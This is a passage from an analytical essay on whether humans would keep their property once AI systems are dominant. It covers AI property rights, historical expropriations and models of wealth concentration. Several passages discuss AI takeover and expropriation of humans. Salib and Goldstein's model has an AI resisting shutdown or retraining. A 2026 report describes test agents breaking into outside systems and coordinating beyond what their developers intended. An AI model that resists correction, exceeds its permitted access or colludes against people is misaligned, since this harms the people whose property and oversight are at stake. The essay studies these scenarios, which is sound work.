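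The C AIs might not fear obsolescence, but Assadi thinks they would still need weaker AIs to work for them, and these might refuse or demand more pay if they saw humans robbed. Suppose a C AI pays weaker AIs 5 a year, and they would ask for 20% more after seeing humans robbed. The extra cost of 1 a year is worth 20 at a discount rate of 5%, so the C AI would leave humans alone if robbing them would gain it less than 20. Filan pointed out that the C AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi said that the weaker AIs could wreck their computers first, and that a good economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, in which case the C AIs would have to replace the ones they had killed.

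Drawing the line between AIs and humans would avoid some of these difficulties, just as ems could protect retired ems and still rob people. The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argues that AIs could agree to respect one another's property without including people. A focal point doesn't rule out this selective expropriation, because AIs could coordinate on a rule that protects only property owned by AIs.

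Assadi does not see why the world would divide between AIs and humans. Most natural divisions among people do not lead to war, and AIs that worked in mixed organizations might have more in common with their human partners than with rival AIs. He thinks that denying AIs rights is what would unite them against people. Slaves who revolted often killed free people regardless of what those people had done, and AIs with no legal standing would be in a similar position. If AIs and humans were subject to the same laws, an AI with a grievance against one company could sue it, and would have less reason to regard all humans as the enemy.

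This answers the fear that AIs would hate humans, but Lermen's objection requires only that AIs trust one another to stop after taking humans' property. They would have some reason to doubt one another, since AIs that had broken one rule for gain might break the new one. They would also have reason to trust one another if the new rule were simple and they had little to gain by breaking it. Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to a new focal point, and they might lose little if every AI could see exactly where the new rule drew the line.

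People's treatment of animals is evidence that the fear of setting a precedent can be very weak. Filan noted that humans expect to share the world with more intelligent machines but still kill pigs, and that even among people who work on AI risk, vegetarians are a minority. Assadi replied that killing animals doesn't break a system of mutual respect, since animals kill one another too. He added that most people have never considered that AIs might copy their example, whereas AIs will always know that more capable AIs are coming.

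### One AI, or many that act as one

If a single AI could run the whole economy by itself, seizing human property would set no precedent for other AIs to follow. Assadi accepts that property rights would be little protection against such an AI, so he has to argue that one is unlikely to emerge. The route usually proposed is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth describe this possibility with a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

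Assadi puts the chance that r has recently been above 1 for AI at about a half. But he notes that AI research has benefited from ever more chips and data, and that an explosion in software alone would be too quick for anyone to build many more chips. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5% to 10%, a personal estimate from data he calls extremely noisy. If AIs improve more gradually, he expects them to surpass people at some tasks long before others, and to use human courts and contracts in the meantime. By the time human labor was obsolete, the AIs would be stuck with a property system that had grown out of the human one.

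Many AIs could be as dangerous as one if they coordinated well enough. Property rights are useful because separate parties cannot fully trust one another, and AIs that had solved that problem would no longer need them. Assadi sees two obstacles to such coordination, even among perfectly rational parties. They may be unable to reveal their true strength without giving up an advantage, or to bind their future selves to a promise. A neural network is a huge collection of numbers whose workings are opaque even to the AI that runs on them, so AIs may not overcome these obstacles by reading one another's code, as some people expect. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in it that a weaker party might lack the skill to find.

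Filan suspected that AIs would eventually coordinate by some means as far beyond ours as language is beyond animal signals. They might, for example, simulate a possible partner in thousands of situations to see whether it would cheat. Assadi replied that some AIs would probably lack any such means, and they would be alarmed by what happened to humans. He also compared Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man could not understand how Amazon organizes its business, but he can still own his cart, and Amazon doesn't take it.

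The ice-cream seller is a weaker example than it looks, because the police can restrain Amazon and the seller could sue if Amazon took his cart. Yudkowsky compares human property titles to an index card laying claim to the sea. His objection concerns a superintelligence that no court could restrain.

Assadi would reply that humans don't need to force a superintelligence to respect their property titles if AIs have their own reasons to enforce them. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether AIs would have an alternative to the existing property system. If AIs could set up a reliable system without humans, they would gain nothing by honoring the old titles. But they might hesitate to tamper with the existing system if they depended on it and feared one another.

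Assadi told Filan that even if AIs received property rights, as he proposes, the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or slavery would be roughly 5% to 10%. Without those rights, he said, it might be twice as high. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some owners to lose their property in them. His proposal is meant to prevent an outcome in which everyone loses everything.

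### Rights as a basis for trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to own property, but for a different reason. They begin with an AI whose goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it. The company would gain by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI would gain by preventing this, because it wants to pursue its own goals. If the AI resisted, governments would probably side with the company, so the AI would have reason to disable humans in general. The table shows their illustrative payoffs.

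| | AIs attack | AIs do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

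Courts could enforce small, ordinary contracts between humans and AIs, but not a treaty, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Humans might give an AI some computing power in return for a vaccine, then make another such deal the next day. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a gain of 3 from every deal, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The AI must be able to keep what it earns and to sue anyone who damages it, so Salib and Goldstein would grant it rights in contract, property and tort (the law of compensation for harm).

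They leave out discounting and say that including it would usually just mean more deals were needed. But if deals are too rare, no number of them is enough. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a deal worth 3 every day forever has a present value of about 22,000, well above the 5,000 from an attack. The same deal once a week is worth only about 3,200. Peace therefore depends on how much trade is worth each year, as in the take-or-trade rule, and not just on whether it can continue indefinitely.

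Even frequent trade does not make peace certain. In the new game, each side should cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate and attack if it expects an attack. If cooperation is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If cooperation is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by giving each side a public sign of what the other intends. Legal rights would serve as a focal point in their argument, as in Assadi's.

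The two arguments differ most in what they require of humans. AIs might trade with people for resources at first, but Salib and Goldstein say that once those resources had changed hands, peace would last only if human labor remained valuable. They think comparative advantage could keep it valuable for a long time, depending on what the AIs were short of. For example, an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers may gain by paying humans to maintain its servers if it is short of chips, because humans don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, which humans do need, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labor became worthless, AIs would again gain most by taking human property at once.

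Assadi's argument is meant for a world in which that has happened. But it requires many AIs that fear one another. Salib and Goldstein instead model the AIs as one player, and suggest that millions of copies of the first human-level AI might act as one. If the copies shared a goal and trusted one another, none would fear being expropriated next, and the protection Assadi describes would disappear. Humans could then rely only on trade or on their power to make a war damaging to the AIs.

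Peace of this kind would not necessarily protect existing property. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each could expect 40% from fighting and would prefer a peaceful split that gave it more. If AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. Humans who owned nearly everything would then gain by handing over most of it to avoid the war, and that would be expropriation under threat.

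Some evidence suggests that owning assets makes people more cautious about conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. Those given the chance were more likely to vote for peace. They had gained a stake in the region's economy, as AIs would gain one in the human economy under either proposal. But they did not have to give up a fortune to vote for peace, and neither side in that conflict was obsolete.

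### What the law allows now

Under current law, AIs own nothing. Salib and Goldstein explain that an AI system has no legal rights or duties and is the property of the company that made it. The company may copy, alter or delete it, and can keep anything it earns. Nobody can enforce a contract against the AI or collect a fine from it. Companies aren't human either, and they can hold property and sue in their own names, but people ultimately own them.

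Some American states have moved to keep AI systems from owning property. Idaho and Utah have laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would expressly bar AI systems from owning property, including land and financial accounts. Supporters of such laws want to keep humans responsible for what AI systems do. If Assadi is right, the laws would also remove one of the AIs' reasons to protect human owners, because AIs that couldn't own property would have none to lose if expropriation spread from humans to them.

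An AI might still control wealth that it could not legally own. Whoever has the password to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, with or without legal title. But an AI that held its savings this way would not need courts to protect them, so it would have less reason to care whether the courts survived.

Changing the law to let AI systems keep their wages would make human shareholders' stakes in AI companies worth less, because they expect to receive what the systems earn. Filan asked why anyone would then build the systems. Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or could keep a share of each AI's income. Filan objected that a company able to train AIs to give up their wages could presumably also train them not to rob people, which would make property rights for AIs unnecessary. Assadi replied that early AIs may be easy to train this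 way, but later ones could drift away from human values, and owners would then need another safeguard.

AIs might also earn too little to have much to lose. If anyone can run another copy of a system, competition will push its wages down towards the cost of the chips and electricity it uses. Most of the income would then go to whoever owned the chips and power stations, who at first would be people. That would benefit human owners, but the AIs' small savings would do little to deter them from taking the owners' property. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, because AIs could soon outnumber people and might coordinate with their copies. Such a limit could also keep AIs' wages higher.

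The only direct evidence on whether capable AI agents respect other people's property comes from systems that own nothing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents that the company had meant to keep apart worked together. These agents intruded on other people's property when doing so helped with their task, and they coordinated better than their developers had expected.

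This is weaker evidence about how AIs that could own property would behave. The companies had set the agents tasks that involved breaking into computers, and some of the agents may not have understood that their targets were real. They also didn't take shares or money to keep. Most importantly, they had no savings to lose, no wages that a court could reduce, and no reason to think that a weaker legal system would harm them. Assadi would expect agents in that position to have little respect for property. A better test would be to give agents money that they could keep or lose and see whether they still broke in.

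## When have stronger groups taken the property of weaker ones?

Assadi's case for giving AIs property rights rests partly on the historical claim that expropriation ruins the economy of whoever carries it out. Many people who fear that human owners will lose their property assume that stronger groups take whatever they can. Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921 is the best example for Assadi's claim, while Tasmania is probably the best for the opposing view. In many other cases, a stronger group took the property of one set of owners, left everyone else's alone and benefited.

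### War Communism

After seizing power in Russia in late 1917, the Bolsheviks expropriated almost everyone who owned anything productive. They nationalized the banks in January 1918 and large factories in June, and by November 1920 they had extended state ownership to workshops with one or two workers. Peasants took over the landlords' estates and mostly shared them out. But from the summer of 1918 the government banned private trade in food and took the peasants' grain at prices far below its value. Historians call these policies War Communism.

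Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922*, estimated what happened to output in the territory that became the Soviet Union.

| Percentage of the 1913 level | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 54 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 22 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 | 54 |
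| Transport | 79 | 21 | 27 | 17 | 21 | 27 |
| Income per head | 77 | 47 | 41 | 41 | 37 | 43 |

By 1919 the average Russian lived on less than the average Western European had in 1500. Russia harvested about 80 million tons of grain in 1913, though historians dispute the figure, and exported 10 million tons. Assadi told AXRP that the harvest fell by 40%, which would leave 48 million tons. In the spring of 1919 a worker in Petrograd (now St. Petersburg) ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day, about half the prewar amount.

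Hungry people left the cities. Koenker (1985), in *Urbanization and Deurbanization in the Russian Revolution and Civil War*, reports that Petrograd shrank from 2.5 million people in 1917 to 700,000 in 1920, and that Moscow lost half of its 2 million. A few cities grew, including Samara, a Volga city close to the grain, which went from 96,000 people in 1910 to 177,000 in 1920.

Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures do not measure the effect of expropriation alone. Income per head had already fallen by 23% in 1917, when the Bolsheviks ruled for only the last weeks of the year. Harrison, in *Russia's national income, war and revolution, 1913-1928*, gives two reasons to doubt that the civil war explains the rest of the fall. Output fell fastest in 1918, but fighting was widespread only in 1919. The government then intensified its policies during 1920, as the war was ending, and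 this contributed to the famine of 1921.

The difference between large and small industry supports him. In 1918 the state took over the large factories but not yet the small workshops. Output fell by 58% in large-scale industry and 5% in small-scale industry. But large factories had also depended on army orders, which dried up when Russia left the World War, and on railways that had almost stopped running. Germany had seized Ukraine, which grew two fifths of the grain in 1913, and bad weather damaged the harvest of 1921. Policy probably did more harm than the fighting, but nobody has been able to say how much more.

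Harrison and Markevich argue that the grain seizures were the main reason the economy did not revive when the fighting ended. A peasant who would lose everything beyond his family's needs had no reason to grow more than that. The historian Lars Lih points out that the shops had nothing to sell him anyway. War Communism is therefore strong evidence about taking output every year from people whose work is needed, but weaker evidence about a single seizure of shares from owners who do no work.

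The damage also took a long time to change the Bolsheviks' minds. The risk of economic collapse deters only people who see it coming and care about it, and according to Trotsky, Lenin had expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within six months. The government gave up War Communism only in 1921, when sailors at the Kronstadt naval base and peasants in Tambov province threatened to start another civil war.

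### The English monasteries

Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries went much better for the people who carried it out. In 1530 there were about 825 monasteries in England and Wales. Together with cathedrals and parish churches, they owned about a third of the land, according to *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015). *The Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Peyton, 2020), a master's dissertation, cites an estimate of 5% to 16% for the monasteries alone. Henry was short of money, and monks were among the leading critics of his break with the Pope.

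Henry VIII began with the weakest monasteries. An act of 1536 closed those with incomes below £200 a year, and its preamble praised the great ones for their good religious life. The heads of about 30 great abbeys had seats in the House of Lords, which passed the act. By 1540 the great abbeys had closed too. In 1547 the government of Henry's son took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead.

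Assadi thinks AIs would fear this sequence, in which each group of religious owners that survived one round lost its property in the next. But the seizures did not spread to landowners outside the Church. Instead, peers, officials and gentry bought most of the monastic land within a few decades, and the acts explicitly protected the tenants who farmed it. When Henry's Catholic daughter Mary restored the Pope's authority in 1554, she had to let the buyers keep what they had bought.

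Tens of thousands of people took up arms against the Crown in 1536 and 1537, partly over taxes. Peyton found that rebellion was much more likely where the Crown had closed small monasteries whose monks had few other options. The rebels lost, and some historians think the part abbots played in the revolt convinced Henry to close every remaining religious house.

When Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, most of the monks and nuns he evicted received some compensation. The Crown gained about £140,000 a year and used part of this to pay them pensions, according to EBSCO's *Henry VIII Dissolves the Monasteries*. The encyclopedia entry *Dissolution of the monasteries* notes that former nuns fared worse than monks and could not marry until the next reign.

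Researchers disagree about whether seizing monastic land helped the economy. Heldring and colleagues compared 16,000 parishes and found that those where monasteries had owned property went on to have higher wheat yields, more textile mills and, in the early nineteenth century, about 10% lower farm employment. They favor the explanation that monasteries could not sell their land and had given few tenants the hereditary, fixed-rent leases common elsewhere, so the new owners could put the land to better use. Peyton found no lasting difference between former monastic land and other land.

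Neither study found lasting damage, but both compare places within England. If the seizures had made every English landowner more afraid to invest, a comparison between parishes would not have detected it. Peyton suggests that the seizures may not have changed the risk of expropriation much, because subjects of any monarch at the time lived with some risk of it.

### Cherokee removal and land reform

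The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s without making its own citizens' property less secure. The Cherokees had a written constitution, a newspaper and thousands of farms, and some of the richer ones owned slaves. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white citizens by lottery. A small Cherokee faction signed a treaty in 1835 that gave up all the tribe's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Soldiers forced out most of the remaining 16,000 or so Cherokees in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 died.

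Assadi doubts that this was in America's interest, arguing that it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and so made later wars more costly. He may well be right, but the Georgians who got the farms did not bear that cost. The case is also awkward for his proposal, since the Cherokees had done much of what he wants AIs and humans to do. They had joined the market economy, made treaties and used the courts, but this did not protect them when white farmers could work the same land.

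Land reform in East Asia after the Second World War turned out better for most of the people involved. In Japan, then under American occupation, the government bought all the farmland that absentee landlords rented out, and most of what resident landlords rented out above about one hectare. It sold the land to the tenants. It paid the landlords a fixed price in bonds, which inflation soon made almost worthless. The share of Japan's farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half before the reform to about a tenth afterwards.

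South Korea limited landholdings to three hectares in 1949 and paid landlords one and a half times a year's harvest in bonds, which lost most of their value to inflation. Taiwan followed in 1953, paying two and a half times a year's harvest, 70% in bonds tied to crop prices and 30% in shares of state companies. These payments protected landlords from inflation, and a few became industrialists.

All three economies then grew extremely fast, which shows that investors will build factories in a country that has just expropriated its landlords if they believe their own property will not be taken next. The growth does not prove that taking land makes a country rich, because land reform was only one of many reasons for it, along with American aid, schooling and exports. The landlords' departure did little harm because most of them supplied land rather than work, and their tenants already knew how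 to grow rice.

Uganda's rulers were just as selective, but with worse results. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave. At least 50,000 left, and the government handed out their shops, factories and farms, often to soldiers. Asians were about 1% of the population but had run much of its trade and industry. The new owners got the buildings and stock but lacked the previous owners' suppliers, credit and experience. By one common estimate, manufacturing output fell by two thirds before Amin lost power in 1979, though his military spending and general misrule also contributed to the fall.

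Within months, Amin extended his seizures from Asians' property to British companies, though the two had only foreign ownership in common. A later government returned thousands of properties to Asian families, mostly in the 1990s.

### Tasmania and India

Assadi himself suggests Tasmania as an example of a stronger group taking everything. The island had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years when the British arrived in 1803, and several thousand people lived there by hunting and gathering. The settlers wanted the Tasmanians' hunting grounds for sheep and had convicts to look after the flocks. Within 30 years, war and disease had killed most of the Tasmanians, and the government moved about 200 survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where most of them died.

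The British could have made a deal with the Tasmanians but did not need one, because the Tasmanians had little that they wanted except land. Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with is doubtful. In 1831 an agent of the colonial government persuaded the last groups still fighting to lay down their arms, partly by making promises that the government did not keep. George Arthur, the governor at the time, later called the lack of a treaty at the beginning a fatal error. Assadi's claim that the Tasmanians later died out is also doubtful, since thousands of Tasmanians today descend from the people Arthur expelled.

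The British Empire left many owners in place in India. Hundreds of princes still ruled about two fifths of the territory in the 1940s, and some royal houses kept their lands until after independence. In Bengal, a 1793 settlement recognized large landlords as owners, subject to a fixed annual tax.

The British needed Indians in a way they did not need Tasmanians. In 1800 India had perhaps 200 million people, of whom only tens of thousands were European. Indian peasants grew the crops, Indian landlords collected the taxes, and Indians made up most of the army. If the British had driven out the population, as they did in Tasmania, they would have had almost nothing to tax.

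India's owners still suffered heavy losses under the British. The tax in Bengal initially took about nine tenths of the rents that landlords collected, and the government sold the estates of those who fell behind. In the 1840s and 1850s the British also annexed several princely states. They stopped after the great rebellion of 1857, which failed but showed them how dangerous more annexations might be. Queen Victoria then promised to respect the princes' rights.

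Other Indians eventually took away most of the princes' privileges. When the princes' states joined independent India, the government promised them and their heirs yearly payments, and wrote the promise into the constitution. Parliament amended the constitution in 1971 to end the payments. The princes had survived foreign conquest because they were useful to the conquerors, but they were not useful to a democratic government in the same way.

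### The samurai

Of all these groups, Japan's samurai came closest to being obsolete while still holding a legal claim to income. They were hereditary warriors who received rice stipends from their lords, and with their families they made up 5% or 6% of the population. In 1871 Japan's new government abolished the lords' domains and took over the stipends, which used up about a third of its revenue. Two years later it introduced conscription, so it could raise an army of peasants and no longer needed the service it was paying the samurai for.

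The government took the stipends away in stages. It taxed them, then offered cash and bonds to anyone who would give them up, and in 1876 made conversion to bonds compulsory. Holders of smaller stipends got better terms. The last column shows the income from the bonds as a share of the old stipend, calculated by multiplying the number of years by the interest rate.

| Yearly stipend | Value of bonds, in years of stipend | Interest | Income from bonds |
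|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 25% to 38% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 47% to 66% |
| Under 100 yen | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 81% to 98% |

On paper, the poorest samurai lost very little, but most had already taken large cuts. A typical holder of the 7% bonds received about 400 yen of them, which paid less than 30 yen a year, well below a laborer's wages. The bonds paid a fixed sum of money, while the stipends had originally been in rice, and the price of rice roughly doubled in the next few years. Many families sold their bonds and spent the money. The great lords received the harshest terms but had the largest holdings. They invested their bonds in new banks and mostly stayed rich.

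Some samurai fought back. The largest revolt, in the southwestern domain of Satsuma in 1877, involved more than 30,000 men, and the government's conscript army defeated it within eight months. The economy did not suffer lasting harm. Other owners' property rights became more secure because the government was giving farmers title deeds to their land at the same time.

Most of the leaders who ended the stipends were samurai themselves, who had grown up with the people they were expropriating and had relatives among them. These ties may explain why they paid compensation, but did not prevent the expropriation. Former samurai could at least find work as officials, teachers and policemen, an option that humans made obsolete by AI would not have.

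### The cases side by side

The table leaves out much detail, especially for the groups whose members had very different fates.

| Case | Was the victims' work needed? | Arms or votes | Same legal system as the takers? | Compensation | Did other owners suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1918–1921 | Yes, especially the peasants' | Some arms | Yes | None, or token prices for grain | Yes, almost all of them |
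| English monasteries | Little | Seats in the Lords; rebel support | Yes | Pensions for most | Other Church bodies did |
| Cherokees | No, settlers replaced them | Few arms, no votes | Partly | Some money and poorer land | Other tribes did |
| Landlords in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | Little | Votes in Japan and South Korea | Yes | Partial, and inflation destroyed much of it | No |
| Ugandan Asians | Yes | Neither | Yes | Late return of some property | Yes, British firms |
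| Tasmanians | No | Spears, no votes | No | None | Not the settlers |
| Indian princes and landlords under the British | Yes, to govern and collect taxes | Some arms | Partly | Most kept their property | Some estates and states were lost |
| Samurai | No longer | Arms, no votes | Yes | Bonds | No |

The third column of answers shows that most of these victims lived under the same law as the people who expropriated them, and that law was often used to take their property. Shared law may therefore not be enough to protect owners, though it does seem to have helped victims get compensation. The monks, the landlords and the samurai all received something, while the Tasmanians got nothing.

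Expropriation did the most economic damage where the victims' work was needed and nobody else could quickly do it, as in Russia and Uganda. The Cherokees were productive, but the people who took their land did not need their work. Under the take-or-trade rule, human owners whose work is no longer needed would have as little protection as the monks and the landlords.

Armed resistance, or the threat of it, did more to change the terms on which groups lost their property than to prevent the loss. The Indian rebellion helped stop annexations, and the threat of revolt probably improved the offer to the samurai. Every group in the table that fought lost its war, except the Russian peasants, who lost their battles but got the grain seizures abolished.

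### What predicts expropriation?

The political scientist Michael Albertus studied land reforms in Latin America and around the world and found that they have mostly happened under autocracy (*Autocracy and Redistribution*, 2015). Many theorists had expected democracies to redistribute land most often, because poor voters outnumber landlords. Albertus argues that a ruler needs both a reason to break up large estates and the ability to do it. The reason is usually that the ruling group has split from the landowners and wants to destroy their power. Rulers have the ability when no court, legislature or other body can block the reform.

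This fits two of the East Asian cases well. American officers owned no Japanese rice fields, and Taiwan's government had fled the Chinese mainland in 1949 and owed nothing to local landlords. South Korea fits less well because an elected assembly passed its land reform law, though under pressure from a more radical reform in the North.

If Albertus is right, owners are safest when the people who control the state own the same kind of property or depend on those who do. A government that drew its power and revenue from AI companies might have little reason to protect small human shareholders, and a government of AIs would have even less. Courts and legislatures that can block a law would still help protect owners, but only if those in power obeyed them.

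Foreign companies are a useful comparison because, like rentiers, they own things in a country where they cannot vote. In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs*, Stephen Kobrin (1980) counted 1,535 foreign firms that 76 developing countries took over between 1960 and 1976. Most of these governments were selective, taking mines, oil wells, power companies and banks much more often than factories that relied on foreign technology.

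In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign mining company loses bargaining power after it invests. Before the investment, the host country needs the company's money and skills, so the company can demand good terms. Once the company has dug the mine and trained local engineers, it cannot take the mine away, and the country needs the company much less. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Human owners could be in the same position if they paid to build an AI workforce that could then run and extend itself without them.

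Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that governments were more likely to seize oil companies when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. High prices increase the gain from seizure, and weak institutions leave fewer people able to prevent it. An AI boom that made human-owned chips and power stations very valuable would increase the temptation to seize them in the same way.

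### How the choice of cases changes the lesson

Assadi chose War Communism because it supports his argument, and a critic could choose the monasteries to argue against him. Even a careful comparison, such as Tasmania with India, is between places that differed in population, disease, climate and distance as well as in how useful their people were to the British. With eight cases and five columns, it is easy to find a pattern that a ninth case would break.

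Hindsight affects the answers in the table too. The pattern becomes true by definition if we judge that Taiwan's landlords were not needed because the economy grew after they lost their land, and that Uganda's Asians were needed because the economy there shrank. A fairer test would use what observers thought beforehand, and Amin's supporters evidently believed that Uganda could manage without its Asian traders.

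Historians know a great deal about Indian princes, who kept archives and palaces, and very little about peoples who lost everything before anyone wrote about them. This makes conquest look gentler than it was. Studying only seizures creates the opposite error, because when a stronger group leaves a weaker one alone, as the other 49 states have done with Alaska, there is no event to study.

All the groups that took property in the table were made up of people, and they still needed other people to work, fight and pay taxes. Even the samurai and the monks lived among millions of people whose labor was useful and whose property their rulers had a reason to protect. There is no historical case in which every human owner was obsolete at once.

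Most foreign owners kept their property. The seized firms in Kobrin's study were only about one in twenty of the foreign firms in developing countries, which implies a risk of roughly 0.3% a year. That is low enough for most investors to accept, but at the same rate about a quarter of firms would lose their property over a century. Seizures peaked in the mid-1970s, when governments were copying one another's oil nationalizations, and had become rare by the mid-1980s.

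## Could humans lose their share of wealth without any theft?

Human owners could keep all the houses and stocks they have and still end up with a tiny part of the world's wealth. This would happen if they saved less than other owners, earned lower returns or made worse bargains for long enough. Trammell and Patel expect most people to fall behind in this way, because they think automation will remove the main thing that has limited inequality.

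### Hammers and hands

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because saving by the rich lowered the return on capital and raised wages. They compare the rich to the owners of all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs another oasis gains, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

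Economists call capital and labor complements when they behave like this, as hammers and hands do. A robot that needs nobody to operate it is a substitute for a worker. A standard formula for output shows how much depends on the difference:

Y = (⅓K^ρ + ⅔L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and ρ measures how easily capital and labor can replace each other. They are complements if ρ is below 0 and substitutes if it is above 0. If K and L both start at 1, owners of capital receive a third of all income. The table shows what happens if capital then grows tenfold while labor and technology stay the same.

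| ρ | Return on each unit of capital | Owners' total income | Total wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (complements) | Falls 98% | Falls 80% | Double | 5% |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | Falls 46% | Rises 5.4 times | Rise 1.7 times | 61% |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | Unchanged | Rises 10 times | Unchanged | 83% |

In the first row, owners who all save more make themselves poorer and their workers richer. In the second row, returns still fall and wages still rise, but not by enough to stop the owners pulling ahead. In the third, nothing holds them back. (Wages hold steady there only because the formula leaves out land and other things that machines cannot make.)

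Trammell and Patel believe the past looked more like the first row. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. An AI workforce would move the economy towards the third row. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and put cheap labor to better use. Each country's income per person would then depend roughly on its starting capital per person.

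### Who earns the best returns?

Once saving no longer lowers returns much, small differences between savers can compound into ever larger gaps in wealth. Rich investors can earn higher returns because some costs of investing are fixed. Checking whether a startup's technology works takes about as much effort for a $10,000 stake as for a $100 million stake, so only the larger investor will pay for it. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

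Many of the most promising companies are also closed to small investors. When Trammell and Patel wrote, the sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI, but an American saving through a workplace retirement account could not. They calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A likely reason is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology, which outsiders find hard to assess and the company does not want to reveal.

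Companies sell shares to the public mainly to gain access to more capital. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, most companies would have little reason to go to that trouble for what Trammell and Patel call "everyone else's nickels".

Small investors have some access to private companies, since anyone who owns Microsoft shares indirectly owns part of OpenAI. AI might also make private companies easier to value, or make it cheap to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel think these factors could narrow the gap but doubt they will close it.

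An ordinary house may do worse than any stock. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or electricity. Most of its value comes from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people, which matters less when nobody commutes. The couple with $230,000 in home equity and $77,400 in stock have three quarters of their wealth in their house. If their stock earned 10% a year and the house gained nothing, their wealth would grow only 2.5% a year, though they would still have somewhere to live. They would do better if the land under the house became scarce.

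How much risk people take also affects their share of wealth. Suppose an investment gains 80% or loses 50% each year, with equal chances. Its average return is 15%, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $90, so someone who put everything into it would probably end up with very little. An investor who kept 37.5% of her wealth in it and the rest in cash would turn $100 into about $106 over the same two years. The Kelly rule gives this percentage, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly this way would almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. Many households could not take such risks with money they needed for food.

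### How fast would a share shrink?

Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and AIs own 1%, and both earn 10% a year. Humans spend 3 points of that and reinvest the other 7, while the AIs spend nothing. The two groups own equal amounts after t years, where

99 × 1.07^t = 1 × 1.10^t

t = ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.07) ≈ 166

If the AIs earn 13%, they catch up after about 84 years.

| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share if AIs earn 10% | Human share if AIs earn 13% |
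|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 times | 96% | 87% |
| 100 | 868 times | 86% | 30% |
| 166 | 75,000 times | 50% | 1% |
| 250 | 22 million times | 9% | 0.01% |

Humans lose most of their share in this example while becoming richer every year. The decline is also easy to miss at first, because after 50 years of equal returns humans have lost only 3 points of their share.

The result depends heavily on how much humans spend. At a 10% return the couple would earn $30,740 a year, and if they spent only 3 percentage points of that return, they would live on about $9,200. If humans spent their whole return, their wealth would not grow and the AIs would catch up in 48 years. Higher returns would shrink humans' share faster but also increase their wealth faster. If everyone earned 100% a year and humans spent 30% of their income, the AIs would catch up in 28 years, by which time humans would be about three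 million times richer.

Nobody knows whether returns like these could last that long. If growth ran into physical limits and returns fell to 3%, humans who kept spending 3% of their wealth each year would stop getting richer, while the AIs' wealth would still grow.

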